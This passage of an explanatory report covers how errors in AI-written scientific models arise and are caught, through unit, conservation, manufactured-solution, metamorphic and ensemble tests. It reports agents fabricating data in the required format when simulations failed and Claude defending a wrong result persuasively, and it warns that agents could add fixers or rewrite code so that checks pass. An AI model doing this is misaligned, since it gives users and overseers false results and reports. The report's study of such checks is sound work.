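Both assistants also left gas density out of the equation for methane transport along the tube. The furnace is so hot that density varies about fourfold there, so without it methane seemed to disappear along the way. The loss looked just like a reaction using up methane at the foil.

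A small error in a boundary condition can greatly change a model's result. In an example that Song and colleagues constructed, a substance spreads around a hole whose wall should let nothing through. If the condition is changed so that the wall absorbs the substance, the model still produces a smooth, plausible picture.

Wrong numbers can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody has a reason to look at them again. In the graphene project, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the mistake lasted through 13 further prompts. Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams.

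Simplifications are harder to count, because every model makes them and what matters is whether anyone agreed to them. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system of agents that builds and analyses epidemic models. In about 30% of its failed tasks, the system had made a convenient assumption that defeated the purpose of the question. AI can also make a model too complicated. Datta and colleagues found that, without written constraints, their GPT-4-era system added groups of people that the scenario did not call for.

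The most worrying errors occur when an agent makes a bad result look good. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the calculations in 30 physics papers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any paper. Some agents couldn't get their simulation to work and instead made up data in the required format.

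An agent can also defend a wrong result. Through three versions of the model, the graphene filled the foil too quickly, and Claude justified this by comparing the speed of the reaction with the speed of the gas supply. The argument used real physics and sounded expert. A user who asks the agent whether a strange result makes sense may only get a more persuasive defense of it. Chiang and He therefore never accepted an AI's explanation as evidence, and relied on hand calculations, conservation checks and published values instead.

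### Do people make fewer mistakes?

None of these studies gave the same tasks to a large group of human modellers, so we can't tell from them how much more often AI is wrong. But in the first version of MooseBench, 34 of the 220 expert references (15%) solved the wrong problem because at least one reaction term had the wrong sign. MOOSE treats a positive k as a loss, as in the equation for chemical A, and it's easy to assume the opposite. The experts' error rate is well below the 41–60% for the first three AI models, but it counts only the mistakes that Song and colleagues found.

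The two factory researchers also built models for two of the small tasks by hand. Each model took them 12 to 14.5 minutes, compared with about a minute and a half for an agent. One researcher made a data-entry error in both of their models, typing an average time into a field meant for a rate.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found a more serious human error in a published model of a robotised workshop that welds foundations for offshore wind turbines. Three Python versions written by Opus agreed closely with each other, but their results were about 6% slower than the published model's. One odd result might have been the agent's mistake, but three similar ones led the researchers to examine the original, which reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building. After they corrected the crane rule in both the model and the agents' instructions, nine new agent-built models came within 0.4%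 of the corrected model.

The correction raised the average time per foundation only from 4.84 to 4.98 working days. But the workshop had to finish one foundation per five-day work week, and with the right crane it did so in only about half of the simulated runs.

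## What do checks of units and conservation catch?

The researchers in these studies recognised most wrong models by comparing them with a reference. A modeller without a reference can still run two checks. A units check tests whether an equation adds or equates only quantities of the same kind. A conservation check tests whether the program creates or loses something that it should only move around, such as people, energy or money.

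### Checking the units

Scientists call the check of units dimensional analysis. A quantity's dimension is its kind, such as length or time, and its unit is the scale for measuring it, such as metres or miles. A modeller can multiply or divide quantities of any dimensions, but can add, subtract or equate them only if their dimensions match.

In the SEIR model, the left side of the first equation is a number of people per day. On the right, β is a rate per day and S, I and N are numbers of people, so the infection term has the units

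(1/day) × people × people / people = people/day

and the two sides match. If the program leaves out the division by N, the term is in people squared per day, and a units check catches the fault. But this works only if "person" counts as a unit. The international system of units treats counts as pure numbers, and then the faulty equation passes.

The other three faults pass a units check in any case. A missing inflow doesn't change the units of the remaining terms. The exchanged rates are both per day, and an infectious period of five days has the same units as one of eight.

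Software can check the units in a whole program. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) describes a checker for Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. The programmer states the units of some variables, and the checker works out the rest. For example, if a line adds two variables, both variables and the result must have the same units. The checker turns each such line into an equation, and if the equations contradict each other, the program uses units inconsistently somewhere.

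Scientists know dimensional analysis well but rarely use unit-checking tools, partly because labelling every variable with its unit takes so much work. The same team had found about 1,000 variables in programs of 10,000 lines. In a collection of small Fortran programs, inferring units automatically cut the number of labels needed by about 80%. *SA4U* (2022) reviews other tools that save more of this work. Phriky-units starts from shared libraries that its makers have already labelled, and Phys guesses units from variable names.

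Inferring units can also hide a fault. If nobody states the units of β in the program with the missing division, the checker infers that β is a rate per person per day, and the units in every equation match. The checker finds the fault only if someone has declared that β is a rate per day. That declaration is part of the specification, so it shouldn't come from the agent that wrote the code. An agent that forgot the division might well choose whatever unit makes its equation balance.

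Few studies report what unit checkers have found in scientific code. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) tried one on Fortran code from an atmospheric model. The documentation was incomplete, so the team had to look up many units in textbooks and papers. In a 127-line module, they found a contradiction between variables that held intermediate results for wind speed. In a 693-line module, they added 28 unit labels and found inconsistent units in several instances of an equation. An undocumented unit conversion caused the inconsistency. The team did not count it as a direct bug, but it could easily mislead a person or an agent translating the code. Two findings are too few to estimate a detection rate.

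The mistakes that AI systems made in the studies above suggest that a units check would catch only a small share of the errors in AI-written models. The most common fault in the MooseBench files was a wrong coefficient, and a wrong number usually has the right units. In the graphene project, the factor that Claude left out of the growth rate was a pure number, so omitting it didn't change the units. Entering carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole is also dimensionally correct. A units check could have caught the inverted density formula, because the inverse of a density is in cubic metres per kilogram.

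### Checking that nothing disappears

A conservation check starts from a budget:

change in stock = inflow − outflow + sources

The stock is the amount present, such as the water in a lake, and the sources are whatever the model creates within the system, with anything it destroys counted as negative. The modeller calculates the change in the stock from its values at the start and end of a run, separately adds up the flows and sources, and subtracts one result from the other. The difference, called the residual, should be zero.

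For the SEIR model, the stock is the whole population, with no births, deaths or travel. When you add the four equations, every term cancels because everyone who leaves one group enters another. S + E + I + R must therefore stay at 1,000.

In the program with the missing inflow, the total falls to about 997.5, so the check catches the fault if its tolerance is tight enough. The discrepancy is only 0.25% of the population, so a modeller who allowed an error of 1% would miss it. Such a loose tolerance is unnecessary because standard numerical methods preserve this total even when their steps are too coarse. Only rounding error should remain, and that is far less than a millionth of a person.

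The program with the missing division passes the conservation check because it takes the same number of people out of one group as it adds to the next, even though that number is far too large. With the simplest numerical method and steps of a tenth of a day, the number of susceptible people falls to about −68 on the sixth step, while the total is still 1,000. A separate check that no group is negative would catch this.

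| Fault | Units check | Conservation check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing division | caught, if people count as a unit and someone has declared β | passes |
| Missing inflow | passes | caught |
| Exchanged rates | passes | passes |
| Wrong infectious period | passes | passes |

Neither the unit check nor the conservation check catches either of the two faults that produce a believable epidemic. A conservation budget is more useful when something can be used up, as in the graphene simulations. There, a carbon budget can distinguish the false loss of methane from a real reaction, because a real reaction leaves the missing carbon on the foil or in another gas.

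### Checking the diagram before the code

A modeller can also write the model in a form that makes leaks difficult to introduce. EPIAGENT, the system that Datta and colleagues built for epidemic models, first draws a flow graph, a diagram with a node for each group and an arrow for each permitted movement. For the SEIR model, the arrows run from S to E, from E to I and from I to R. If a program computes one number for each arrow, subtracts that number from the group at the tail and adds it to the group at the head, the total cannot change. Modellers call this conservation by construction, and it rules out the missing inflow.

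In EPIAGENT, however, a language model writes the code from the graph, so the guarantee depends on how closely the code follows the graph. The system therefore checks the finished program again, to confirm that it matches the graph, that no group has a negative number of people, and that the total population stays constant. When Datta and colleagues left such rules out, the fitted model could match the data closely even though the program gained or lost people.

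A conservation check can miss an error if it is worded too loosely. The paper's rule requires the changes in all groups to sum to zero, apart from deaths. But in one of the paper's examples, the AI verifier planned to check only that the groups, as fractions of the population, added up to no more than 1. The program with the missing inflow would pass that check, because its total falls to 0.9975.

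Checking the graph can also catch faults that leave the total number of people unchanged. For example, an arrow from susceptible straight to recovered lets people recover from a disease they never had. EPIAGENT rejects that arrow, along with any arrow out of the dead group. Without the graph checks, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in over 87% of cases. In some of the other cases, the curves still looked believable, which is a good reason to inspect the graph rather than the curves.

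Some of the rules are modelling choices, though. EPIAGENT does not allow a direct transition from susceptible to infectious, which would exclude the SIR model, a standard model with no exposed stage. Datta and colleagues describe an arrow from vaccinated to exposed as a violation of basic disease progression. Yet their COVID-19 scenarios assume a vaccine that is 65% effective, so some vaccinated people should still catch the disease.

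They also print a program that fitted the data well but whose equation for deaths they judged invalid, because it computed deaths as a fraction of recoveries. The program passes the conservation check because it removes the dead from the infectious group, and it passes the units check because the fraction is a pure number. Their objection seems to be more about how the equation describes deaths than about the numbers it produces. Recoveries are γI per day, so a fixed fraction of them is the same as a constant death rate among infectious people, which their own example of a correct graph allows.

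### The identity left out of an economic model

In economics, money is conserved in the sense that every payment by one party is a receipt for another. Stock-flow consistent models apply this rule to a whole economy, including the debts and savings that build up from year to year. Exploring Economics' *Stock flow consistent macroeconomics* gives the example of an economy without foreign trade, where the private sector's net lending and the government's net lending must add up to zero.

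Consider an economy with households, firms and a government. The government spends 26 in the first year and taxes wages at 20%. Households start with no savings and spend 60% of their income after tax. Firms pay everything they earn as wages. Total income Y is household spending plus government spending, so

Y = 0.6 × 0.8 × Y + 26

which gives Y = 50. Taxes are then 10, household spending is 24, and households save the remaining 16 as cash. The government's deficit is 26 − 10 = 16, which it covers by issuing new cash. In the table, a plus sign means money coming in and a minus sign means money going out or into savings.

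| | Households | Firms | Government | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | −24 | +24 | 0 | 0 |
| Government spending | 0 | +26 | −26 | 0 |
| Wages | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| New cash | −16 | 0 | +16 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program calculates household saving from the households' column and new cash from the government's column. The two must be equal, but this follows from the model's other equations, so modellers leave it out of the solution and check afterwards that it holds. If the code for household saving didn't subtract taxes, it would give 26 instead of 16, and a modeller could trace the gap of 10 to the missing taxes.

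The check works only if the identity is left out of the code. An agent could set household saving equal to the new cash, and the two would then agree regardless of mistakes in the rest of the code.

A wrong assumption about behaviour also passes these checks. If the program has households spend 50% of their after-tax income instead of 60%, total income falls to 43.3, which is 13% too low. The accounts still balance, because household saving and the deficit are both 17.3. Exploring Economics warns against confusing accounting identities, which are tautologies, with descriptions of behaviour.

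### Leaks in published climate models

The budgets of published climate models often don't close. In *A Mass and Energy Conservation Analysis of Drift in the CMIP6 Ensemble* (2021), Irving, Hobbs and colleagues examined models from CMIP6, an international project in which climate centres run the same experiments and publish the output. They used control runs, which keep greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. The ocean absorbs nearly all the surplus energy in the climate system, so over a long run three quantities should agree: the net energy entering at the top of the atmosphere, the heat entering the sea surface, and the increase in the ocean's stored heat.

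For the Australian model ACCESS-CM2, which Irving and colleagues present as typical, the figures were 0.37, 0.02 and 0.18 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That left 0.19 watts per square metre unaccounted for between the top of the atmosphere and the ocean's store of heat.

The leak is less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is about 240 watts per square metre. But people use the model to study the real planet's energy imbalance, a gain of only 0.4 to 1.0 watts per square metre. The leak is between a fifth and a half of that. A reasonable tolerance for a climate model is therefore a small fraction of the signal being studied. *A total energy error analysis of dynamical cores and physics-dynamics coupling* (Lauritzen and Williamson, 2019) gives 0.01 watts per square metre as the usual standard, about 1% of the imbalance.

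The gap between the heat entering the sea surface and the heat stored in the ocean had a different cause. Irving and colleagues learned from people who knew the model that the published figure for surface heat left out several contributions, including the effect of falling snow. Adding these closed the gap. The ocean model had conserved heat, and the mistake was in the published data.

The water budget was worse. The evaporation and rainfall in ACCESS-CM2 implied that the atmosphere lost about 1.5% of its water vapour every year, but the amount of vapour barely changed. Either the model was adding water somewhere or the published data left out some of the flows.

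Scientists usually deal with slow trends like this by subtracting the control run's trend from the run they want to study. This approximately closed the energy budget in most models, but it did not close the atmospheric water budget in any. In the newer models, the typical energy leak was smaller than in the previous round of the project, but the drift in the atmosphere's water flows was larger.

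Subtracting a model's drift can fail for energy too. In *Monte Carlo drift correction* (2023), Grandey, Koh and colleagues tried it on 16 models. In four of them, the ocean still absorbed more energy than had entered the entire climate system, in every future scenario they examined. They also describe how the developers of the British model UKESM1 tuned it to keep the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere close to zero. The tuning worked, but the model's ocean steadily lost heat, which hid the ocean's human-caused warming during the 20th century in the uncorrected run.

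When a model's carbon budget doesn't balance, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the records are faulty. In *Investigating carbon and nitrogen conservation in reported CMIP6 Earth system model data*, Tang, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) compared the change in the carbon stored on land with the published flows of carbon into and out of it for 12 models. The two agreed to within 5.5 billion tonnes over each experiment in five models, but differed by as much as 532 billion tonnes in the others.

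Tang and colleagues think the models probably conserve carbon, because the net flow, when published as a single figure, usually matches the change in storage. Gaps appear when someone adds up the net flow from its parts, because many centres did not publish all of them. For one model, the gap over the historical period fell from 115 to 3 billion tonnes once Tang and colleagues included emissions from land-use change, which the centre had published under a variable from an older list. The net flow for two other models had the wrong sign, apparently because one official document defined it as positive into the land and another described it as running from land to air.

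A smaller difficulty was that an exact residual requires the stock at the start and end of each period, but the project publishes monthly averages. Tang and colleagues therefore had to estimate the changes in stock from neighbouring months. An AI-built model can avoid this problem if it saves the stock at the start and end of each period and every flow as the program uses it.

Investigating wrong energy figures can reveal a serious bug. E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate-modelling project, describes a case from a high-resolution run of another American model. Scientists noticed that the energetics and the atmosphere's variability were wrong, and traced both problems to a mistake in how the program divided time into steps. Most of the developers' automated checks tested only the average climate.

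### Totals that close for the wrong reason

Leaks can cancel in a global sum. Irving and colleagues found that the Japanese MIROC models lost about 3.5 watts per square metre overall, the sum of a leak of −41.5 in the ocean and one of +38.0 elsewhere. If the second leak had been slightly larger, the total would have been zero.

The same can happen within one submodel. Lauritzen and Williamson measured the energy errors in a version of the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM), the atmospheric component of a widely used American climate model.

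| Source of the error | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Changes in air pressure when water enters or leaves the air | about +0.3 |
| Different formulas for energy in two parts of the program | about +0.6 |
| The numerical method for the movement of air | about −0.6 |
| Adding heating and other changes in small instalments | about +0.5 |

The second and third errors cancel. A programmer who corrected only the numerical method would raise the sum from 0.8 to 1.4 and might conclude that the correction was a mistake. For this reason, Lauritzen and Williamson recommend a detailed budget that keeps each source separate. legoESM, the Earth system model written by coding agents, also has term-by-term budgets.

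They also found that simple tests can greatly understate a program's error. The numerical method's error was only 0.02 watts per square metre in a test without moisture, 0.14 on an imaginary planet covered by water, and 0.6 with real mountains and moist air. A coding agent that tested conservation only in the simplest case would report an error 30 times too small.

Climate modellers often restore the total with a fixer, code that measures the global energy error and cancels it. CAM's fixer changes the temperature by the same small amount everywhere. This prevents a slow drift over a long run, but it doesn't put the energy back where the model lost it. Harrop, Pritchard and colleagues (2022), in *Conservation of Dry Air, Water, and Energy in CAM*, illustrate the problem with a model that divides the atmosphere into n columns, only one of which has an error, ε. The fixer subtracts the average,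 ε/n, from every column. The faulty column keeps an error of ε(1 − 1/n), and every other column gains an error of −ε/n.

If one of 100 columns has an error of 40 watts per square metre, the fixer subtracts 0.4 from every column, leaving an error of 39.6 in the faulty column and introducing an error of −0.4 in each of the other 99. The errors then sum to exactly zero. Harrop and colleagues found errors as large as 40 watts per square metre, averaged over a year, in the rainiest regions of CAM. Water vapour in the model carries several kinds of energy, but all except the latent heat disappear when it condenses.

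Replacing the global fixer with one that corrected each column separately changed rainfall considerably, especially its variability. Neither version is fully right, because condensed water carried no energy in either. But the change shows that CAM's rainfall depends on an accounting choice that no check of the global total would reveal.

Not every energy error has such an effect. *Energy considerations in the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM)* reports that an earlier version of the model used a wrong formula for energy, both when passing results between processes and in the fixer. Ten-year runs with the right and wrong formulas hardly differed, mainly because of a second inconsistency in the program, which used something close to the right formula at one important step. When the team used the wrong formula there too, the results changed significantly.

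Lauritzen, Kevlahan and colleagues found three main kinds of energy error in a global atmosphere model. Running the model on a finer grid does not generally reduce two of them, because they come from incomplete or inconsistent equations. Better code can reduce some errors at their source. In *Impact of numerical choices on water conservation in the E3SM Atmosphere Model*, Zhang, Rasch and colleagues (2018) traced several sources of water error in that model and reduced them. They warn that even small errors in the water budget can build up over a simulated century. E3SM's *Conservation of mass, energy, and water* lists an energy fixer in the full model, with a note that the goal should be to remove it eventually.

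Fixers are a particular risk with coding agents, because a fixer is the quickest way to pass a conservation test. In the epidemic program with the missing inflow, an agent could add one line that rescales the four groups to a total of 1,000 after every step. The residual would disappear, but the program would still produce no epidemic. If a model needs a fixer, the program should record the residual before the correction, and the modeller should test that residual instead of the corrected total.

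Datta and colleagues similarly treated a negative rate as a sign that the model's flow graph was wrong. Fitting a model to data in EPIAGENT often produced negative rates, which make no sense for a disease. They had the system revise the graph instead of forcing every rate to be positive.

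## How can model code be tested when the correct output is unknown?

The program with the exchanged rates passes both the units check and the conservation check. To catch the error, a modeller needs a test that depends on the values of the rates. Nobody knows the full output of a new model in advance, but modellers often know the answer in a special case or how the output must change when the input changes.

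### Special cases with a known answer

Checking the program's output against the final-size equation reveals the exchanged rates, because the program reports 58% instead of 89%. This check can't reveal a wrong progression rate, σ, because the final size doesn't depend on it. Early growth does, according to the formula (r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ. With the stated rates, infections should double every 4.7 days at first. If a program uses 1/30 for the progression rate instead of 1/3, they double about every 19 days.

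A modeller can also switch off part of the model. With a transmission rate of zero, the number of infectious people should fall from 100 to 100 × e^(−0.2t) after t days, or 13.5 after ten days. The program with the exchanged rates gives 3.6 instead. But this test doesn't catch the missing division or the missing inflow, because the faulty terms are zero when nobody infects anyone.

A program can match a known exact solution and still contain errors if that solution doesn't test every term in the equations. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) gives the example of a fluid between two plates, one of which slides past the other. In the exact solution, the fluid's speed rises in a straight line from one plate to the other, which makes the term for friction within the fluid zero. A program could compute that term wrongly and still match.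 According to *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (Roache, 2019), some early accuracy claims for commercial flow software rested on problems like this one, which never used the terms for fluid carrying its own momentum.

The wrong infectious period still passes every test of this kind, because the formula contains the same mistaken five days as the program.

### Refining the steps

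Theory also predicts how fast a program's error should shrink as its steps get smaller. If h is the step size, the error is roughly C × h^p, where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Halving the steps halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. When the exact answer is available, two runs are enough to measure the order:

p = ln(coarse error / fine error) / ln(coarse step / fine step)

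The table applies this to the 100 infectious people, of whom 13.53 should remain after ten days. The first program uses the simplest method, which multiplies the number remaining by 1 − γh at each step. The second uses a second-order method, which multiplies it by 1 − γh + (γh)²/2. The third is meant to use the same second-order method but is missing the division by 2.

| Step | Simplest method, error in people | Second-order method | Second-order method with the slip |
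|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −2.80 | +0.21 | +3.96 |
| 1/2 day | −1.38 | +0.049 | +1.63 |
| 1/4 day | −0.68 | +0.012 | +0.74 |
| Observed order (last two rows) | 1.01 | 2.06 | 1.14 |

The faulty program still gets closer to the right answer as the steps shrink. With steps of a hundredth of a day, it is off by less than 0.03 of a person, an error most people would accept. The order of accuracy reveals the fault, because it approaches 1 when it should approach 2. Roy ranks checking the order as more demanding than expert judgement, measuring the error on one grid, or checking only that the error shrinks. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, also reports an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which a tighter tolerance caught more faults.

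The test can be almost too sensitive. Roache mentions programs in which a cruder formula at a single boundary point lowered the order of the whole solution but hardly changed the size of the error. A low order also doesn't always mean a bug. When Pautz tested a radiation transport program in 2001, some measures of the error shrank at second order where he had expected third. He had based that expectation on a one-dimensional analysis, but the program worked in three dimensions.

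Without an exact answer, a modeller can still run the program at three step sizes and check whether the differences between the runs shrink at the right rate. This helps estimate how much error the step size adds to a result. It doesn't detect the exchanged rates, because the program with that mistake still converges at exactly the right order, but to the wrong result, an epidemic that infects 58% of the town.

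### Making up the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions gets round the shortage of exact answers. The tester picks an answer and then changes the problem so that the answer is correct. The equation for chemical A in the tube, which spreads at a rate set by D and turns into B at rate k, shows how it works:

∂A/∂t − D ∂²A/∂x² + kA = 0

1. Choose a solution, such as A = 2 + sin(x − t), a wave that travels along the tube. No real chemical would behave like this, which doesn't matter, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

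2. Substitute it into the left side of the equation. The result is not zero but Q = −cos(x − t) + D sin(x − t) + k(2 + sin(x − t)).

3. Add Q to the right side of the equation in the program, as if somebody were pumping the chemical in and out of the tube. The wave is now the exact solution. Take the starting values and the values at the ends of the tube from the wave as well.

4. Run the program on several grids and compare the observed order with the theoretical one.

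A program that has −kA instead of +kA will converge to something other than the wave, however fine the grid is. Experts made this mistake in 15% of the first MooseBench reference files. But the test would miss any error in the spreading term if the chosen solution were A = 2 + x − t, because its second derivative is zero.

Roy describes a larger application, to frictionless supersonic gas flow. The team ran two flow programs on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both programs were supposed to be second order. One approached an order of 2, and the other approached an order slightly above 2.

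Roache and his colleague Steinberg first used the method in the 1980s to test about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that computer algebra software had written. Roache says nobody could have checked that program by reading it. People now have the same difficulty with code written by coding agents, so the precedent is encouraging.

The best evidence on how many faults the method finds is a blind test from Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a Sandia National Laboratories report. As Roache describes it, Knupp secretly put mistakes into a full fluid-flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then tested each version. The 21 cases included one with no mistake and several with problems outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step. Salari found all ten errors that would have affected accuracy and several less serious ones,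 but missed several formal mistakes that did not change the order of accuracy.

Catching ten out of ten errors is impressive, but ten is a small sample. A method that catches only 74% of such errors would also catch all ten about one time in 20. And Knupp, an expert in numerical methods, chose the mistakes, so they may not resemble the ones a coding agent makes.

Roache thinks that verification of this kind can be finished, like a proof. Once a program reaches the right order of accuracy on a solution that uses every term, simpler tests add almost nothing. A tester can manufacture an exact solution for a hard case, which is a good answer to the objection from Oreskes and colleagues that exact solutions exist only for easy cases. But the verification holds only for the combination of options that the tester ran, so a program with many options needs many tests. It also no longer holds after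 an agent edits the code, although the tester can rerun the same test after every edit.

William Rider, another specialist, complains that source terms like Q are difficult to derive and prone to error. Roache replies that computer algebra does most of the derivation. A coding agent could probably derive Q too, but it has to do so from the specification. If the agent that wrote the program derives Q from its own misreading of the equation, the program will pass the test despite the error.

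The method misses mistakes that only make a program slow or fragile. It also doesn't test approximations that a finer grid does not improve, such as how far away the modeller has placed the edge of the simulated region. Because the test run has its own inputs, it won't reveal a wrong number in the input file for the real run. The method is also harder to apply when a model contains sudden changes. Roy called shock waves an open research issue in 2004, and Roache lists several later ways of handling them. An epidemic model that closes schools when hospitals fill up contains the same kind of jump.

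A neural network inside a model usually has no theoretical order of convergence to compare with. For models with learned parts, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues recommend starting with idealised test problems and then moving on to realistic benchmarks (*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, 2025).

### Comparing one run with another

Metamorphic relations describe how a model's output should respond to a change in its inputs, so they can be tested without knowing the correct output. In the SEIR model, for example, doubling the population and the starting number in every group should double every curve. Slowing the progression from exposed to infectious should leave the total number of people infected unchanged. Reducing transmission throughout the epidemic should never increase that total.

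| Fault | Double every group | Halve the progression rate | Lower the transmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing division | caught, from the early curves | passes | passes |
| Missing inflow | passes | passes | passes |
| Exchanged rates | passes | caught only if the program has crossed its inputs | passes |
| Wrong infectious period | passes | passes | passes |

When the division is missing, new infections start at about 500 a day in the town of 1,000 and about 2,000 a day in the doubled town, four times as many instead of twice as many. A modeller who compared only the final share infected would see 100% in both towns and miss the fault.

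The progression and recovery rates can be swapped in the code or by the person entering them. If the code swaps them, it uses the value entered for progression as the recovery rate. Halving the progression rate then raises the final size from 58% to 94%, which exposes the fault. If the code is correct but someone typed the two values into the wrong boxes, every relation still holds, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake.

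Relations based on symmetry work the same way. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) proposes rotating the simulated region by 90 degrees and checking that the results rotate with it. If the grid cells aren't square, this test can detect code that uses a cell's east–west width where it needs the north–south width, but it misses a coefficient that is wrong in the same way in both directions.

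Relations about interventions are the easiest to get wrong, although they look like the easiest to write. For example, stricter contact restrictions don't always lead to fewer infections. Suppose the town keeps its restrictions for a year and then lifts them. Mild restrictions that cut R0 from 2.5 to 1.53 let about 60% of people catch the disease, after which too few susceptible people remain for it to spread again. Strict restrictions that cut R0 to 1 hold infections to a few percent during the year, but the epidemic takes off after they are lifted, and about 88% of people eventually catch the disease. A correct program would therefore fail a test that expects stricter restrictions to always reduce infections, and an agent told to make all tests pass might break the program to satisfy that test.

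Raunak and Olsen, in *Metamorphic Testing on the Continuum of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, argue that such relations can serve validation as well as verification. That seems right, but the tester has to know which purpose a relation serves. A relation derived from the equations tests the code, while one based on beliefs about epidemics also tests the equations, and a failure might mean that the belief is wrong.

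Ramanathan, Steed and Pullum (2012) applied the technique to SEIR-type models, including ones with births and deaths and ones with several host species, in *Verification of compartmental epidemiological models using metamorphic testing*. They combined it with a visualisation tool and with model checking, a formal method that searches a program's possible states. For programs that solve equations like the one for chemical A, *Testing Scientific Software* reports that metamorphic tests found faults that tests against special known values could not. It also warns that people choose the relations by hand and can overlook the one that would have revealed the fault.

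Larger epidemic models are harder to test. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (2022) describes the difficulties with Covasim, a model that simulates individual people and that several governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic. A serious run can take hours, the results vary with the random numbers, and nobody knows the right output for most scenarios. Many of Covasim's tests seemed to leave the user to decide whether a result was correct.

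When a model's results are random, a tester has to compare the averages or distributions of many runs, which takes much more computation. In a PhD thesis, Andrew Clark reduced this computation by using causal inference to predict the outcomes of metamorphic tests from a small number of existing runs. Patrick and colleagues (2016) tested a random model of a citrus disease that informs policy, using a search program to look for the inputs at which two implementations of the model differed most. The search revealed differences that people would have struggled to see, but it could not reveal a mistake that both implementations shared.

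### When tiny differences grow

Comparing runs is even harder in a climate model, because the atmosphere is chaotic. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), an American climate model with more than 2.5 million lines of code, gives identical output, down to the last digit, when run twice on the same machine from the same starting point. But *HECT* (2020) explains that moving the code to a new machine, or rewriting it in a way that should make no difference, can change the last digit of some numbers. The difference then grows until the two runs have different weather. A bug also produces different weather, so different weather alone doesn't show that the code has a bug.

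CESM's developers used to settle the matter by running both versions for about 400 simulated years and having climate scientists compare them. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015) introduced a quicker way, which judges the changed version against a large set of accepted runs, called an ensemble. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, set out the current procedure:

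1. Run the accepted version many times for nine time steps, or 4.5 simulated hours. Change the starting temperatures each time by an amount of the order of 10⁻¹⁴.

2. Average each output variable over the whole globe.

3. Combine the averages into independent components, so that the test takes account of how variables go together. Heavy rain is normal and so is a clear sky, but heavy rain from a clear sky is suspicious.

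4. Run the changed version three times. It fails if at least three components fall outside the normal range in at least two of the three runs.

The last rule prevents false alarms. Suppose a model has 26 components, the number Price-Broncucia and colleagues chose for a second atmosphere model, MPAS-A. Suppose also that the components vary independently and that "normal" means within two standard deviations of the mean. If one unusual component in any of the three runs were enough to fail the test, a harmless change would fail about 97% of the time. Under the actual rule, it would fail about once in 2,000 tests.

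Modellers now use versions of this test on rewritten code. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), an agent translated the Japanese atmosphere model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The researchers ran both versions for ten simulated days and measured how far the translation departed from the Fortran ensemble, in units of the ensemble's spread. They also compared individual routines with the originals. *CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) describes a rewritten land model that its developers compared with the original on 32 variables over five simulated years. They report that, during development, any error in the new code pushed the differences well above the level that rounding alone produces. This is good evidence that the comparison is sensitive, but it covers only the errors they noticed, and the comparison would not have revealed an error whose effects stayed below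 the rounding level.

The test cannot show which version is right. If the accepted runs contain a bug, code that reproduces the bug passes and code that fixes it may fail. The test also cannot show whether a change meant to alter the results, such as a new physical process, is correct. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) describes such changes as a common part of model development. A newly built model has no accepted runs, so an ensemble can only help detect errors introduced later.

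Global averages can also hide a change that moves heat or rain from one place to another. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say that this has not been a problem for CESM's atmosphere, where almost any realistic change shifts some average. But in a global ocean model, which has far fewer output variables, averaging completely erased the effects of the changes.

A failed test doesn't show where the fault is. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) reports that tracing one failure in CESM took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition in equal measure. The paper then automates part of that search.

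### Automating the checks

Many of these tests follow fixed rules, so software could apply them to every program that an AI system writes. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports striking results from doing so. The paper's only author, Chengshuai Yang, works for NextGen PlatformAI C Corp, the company developing the system, a connection the paper calls a significant conflict of interest.

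One AI agent turns a request into a written specification, and another writes and runs the code. The Judge, which sits between them, checks units, boundary conditions, stability and expected convergence before the run, and conservation, symmetry and physical limits afterwards. Without the Judge, 56 of 134 test cases (42%) ended in a silent failure. The checks before the run cut this to eight, and adding the checks afterwards cut it to two (1.5%). Both remaining failures involved a point where the equations have more than one solution, as when a column under too much weight can buckle to either side.

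The 134 cases include 12 that Yang used to design the checks and 50 that he wrote to be difficult. The other 72 are more informative, because 12 outside scientists supplied them from their own research and an independent coordinator managed the test. On those cases the system succeeded 89% of the time with the Judge and 53% without it. Of the eight cases that failed with the Judge, only one produced a wrong answer, while the Judge rejected five and two ran out of memory.

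Yang's error bounds assume that the specification is correct, but a language model writes that specification. Given 20 requests designed to mislead it, the model wrote the wrong equations four times. The Judge caught all four according to one passage of the paper, but 75% of them according to another.

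## Do sound submodels make a sound whole?

A climate model usually combines several programs, called submodels, for the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land. Different teams write the submodels and test each one alone. When the submodels run together, they exchange quantities, which is called coupling. A coding agent can build a large model in the same way, one tested piece at a time, but the whole can fail even if every piece has passed its tests.

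### What submodels exchange

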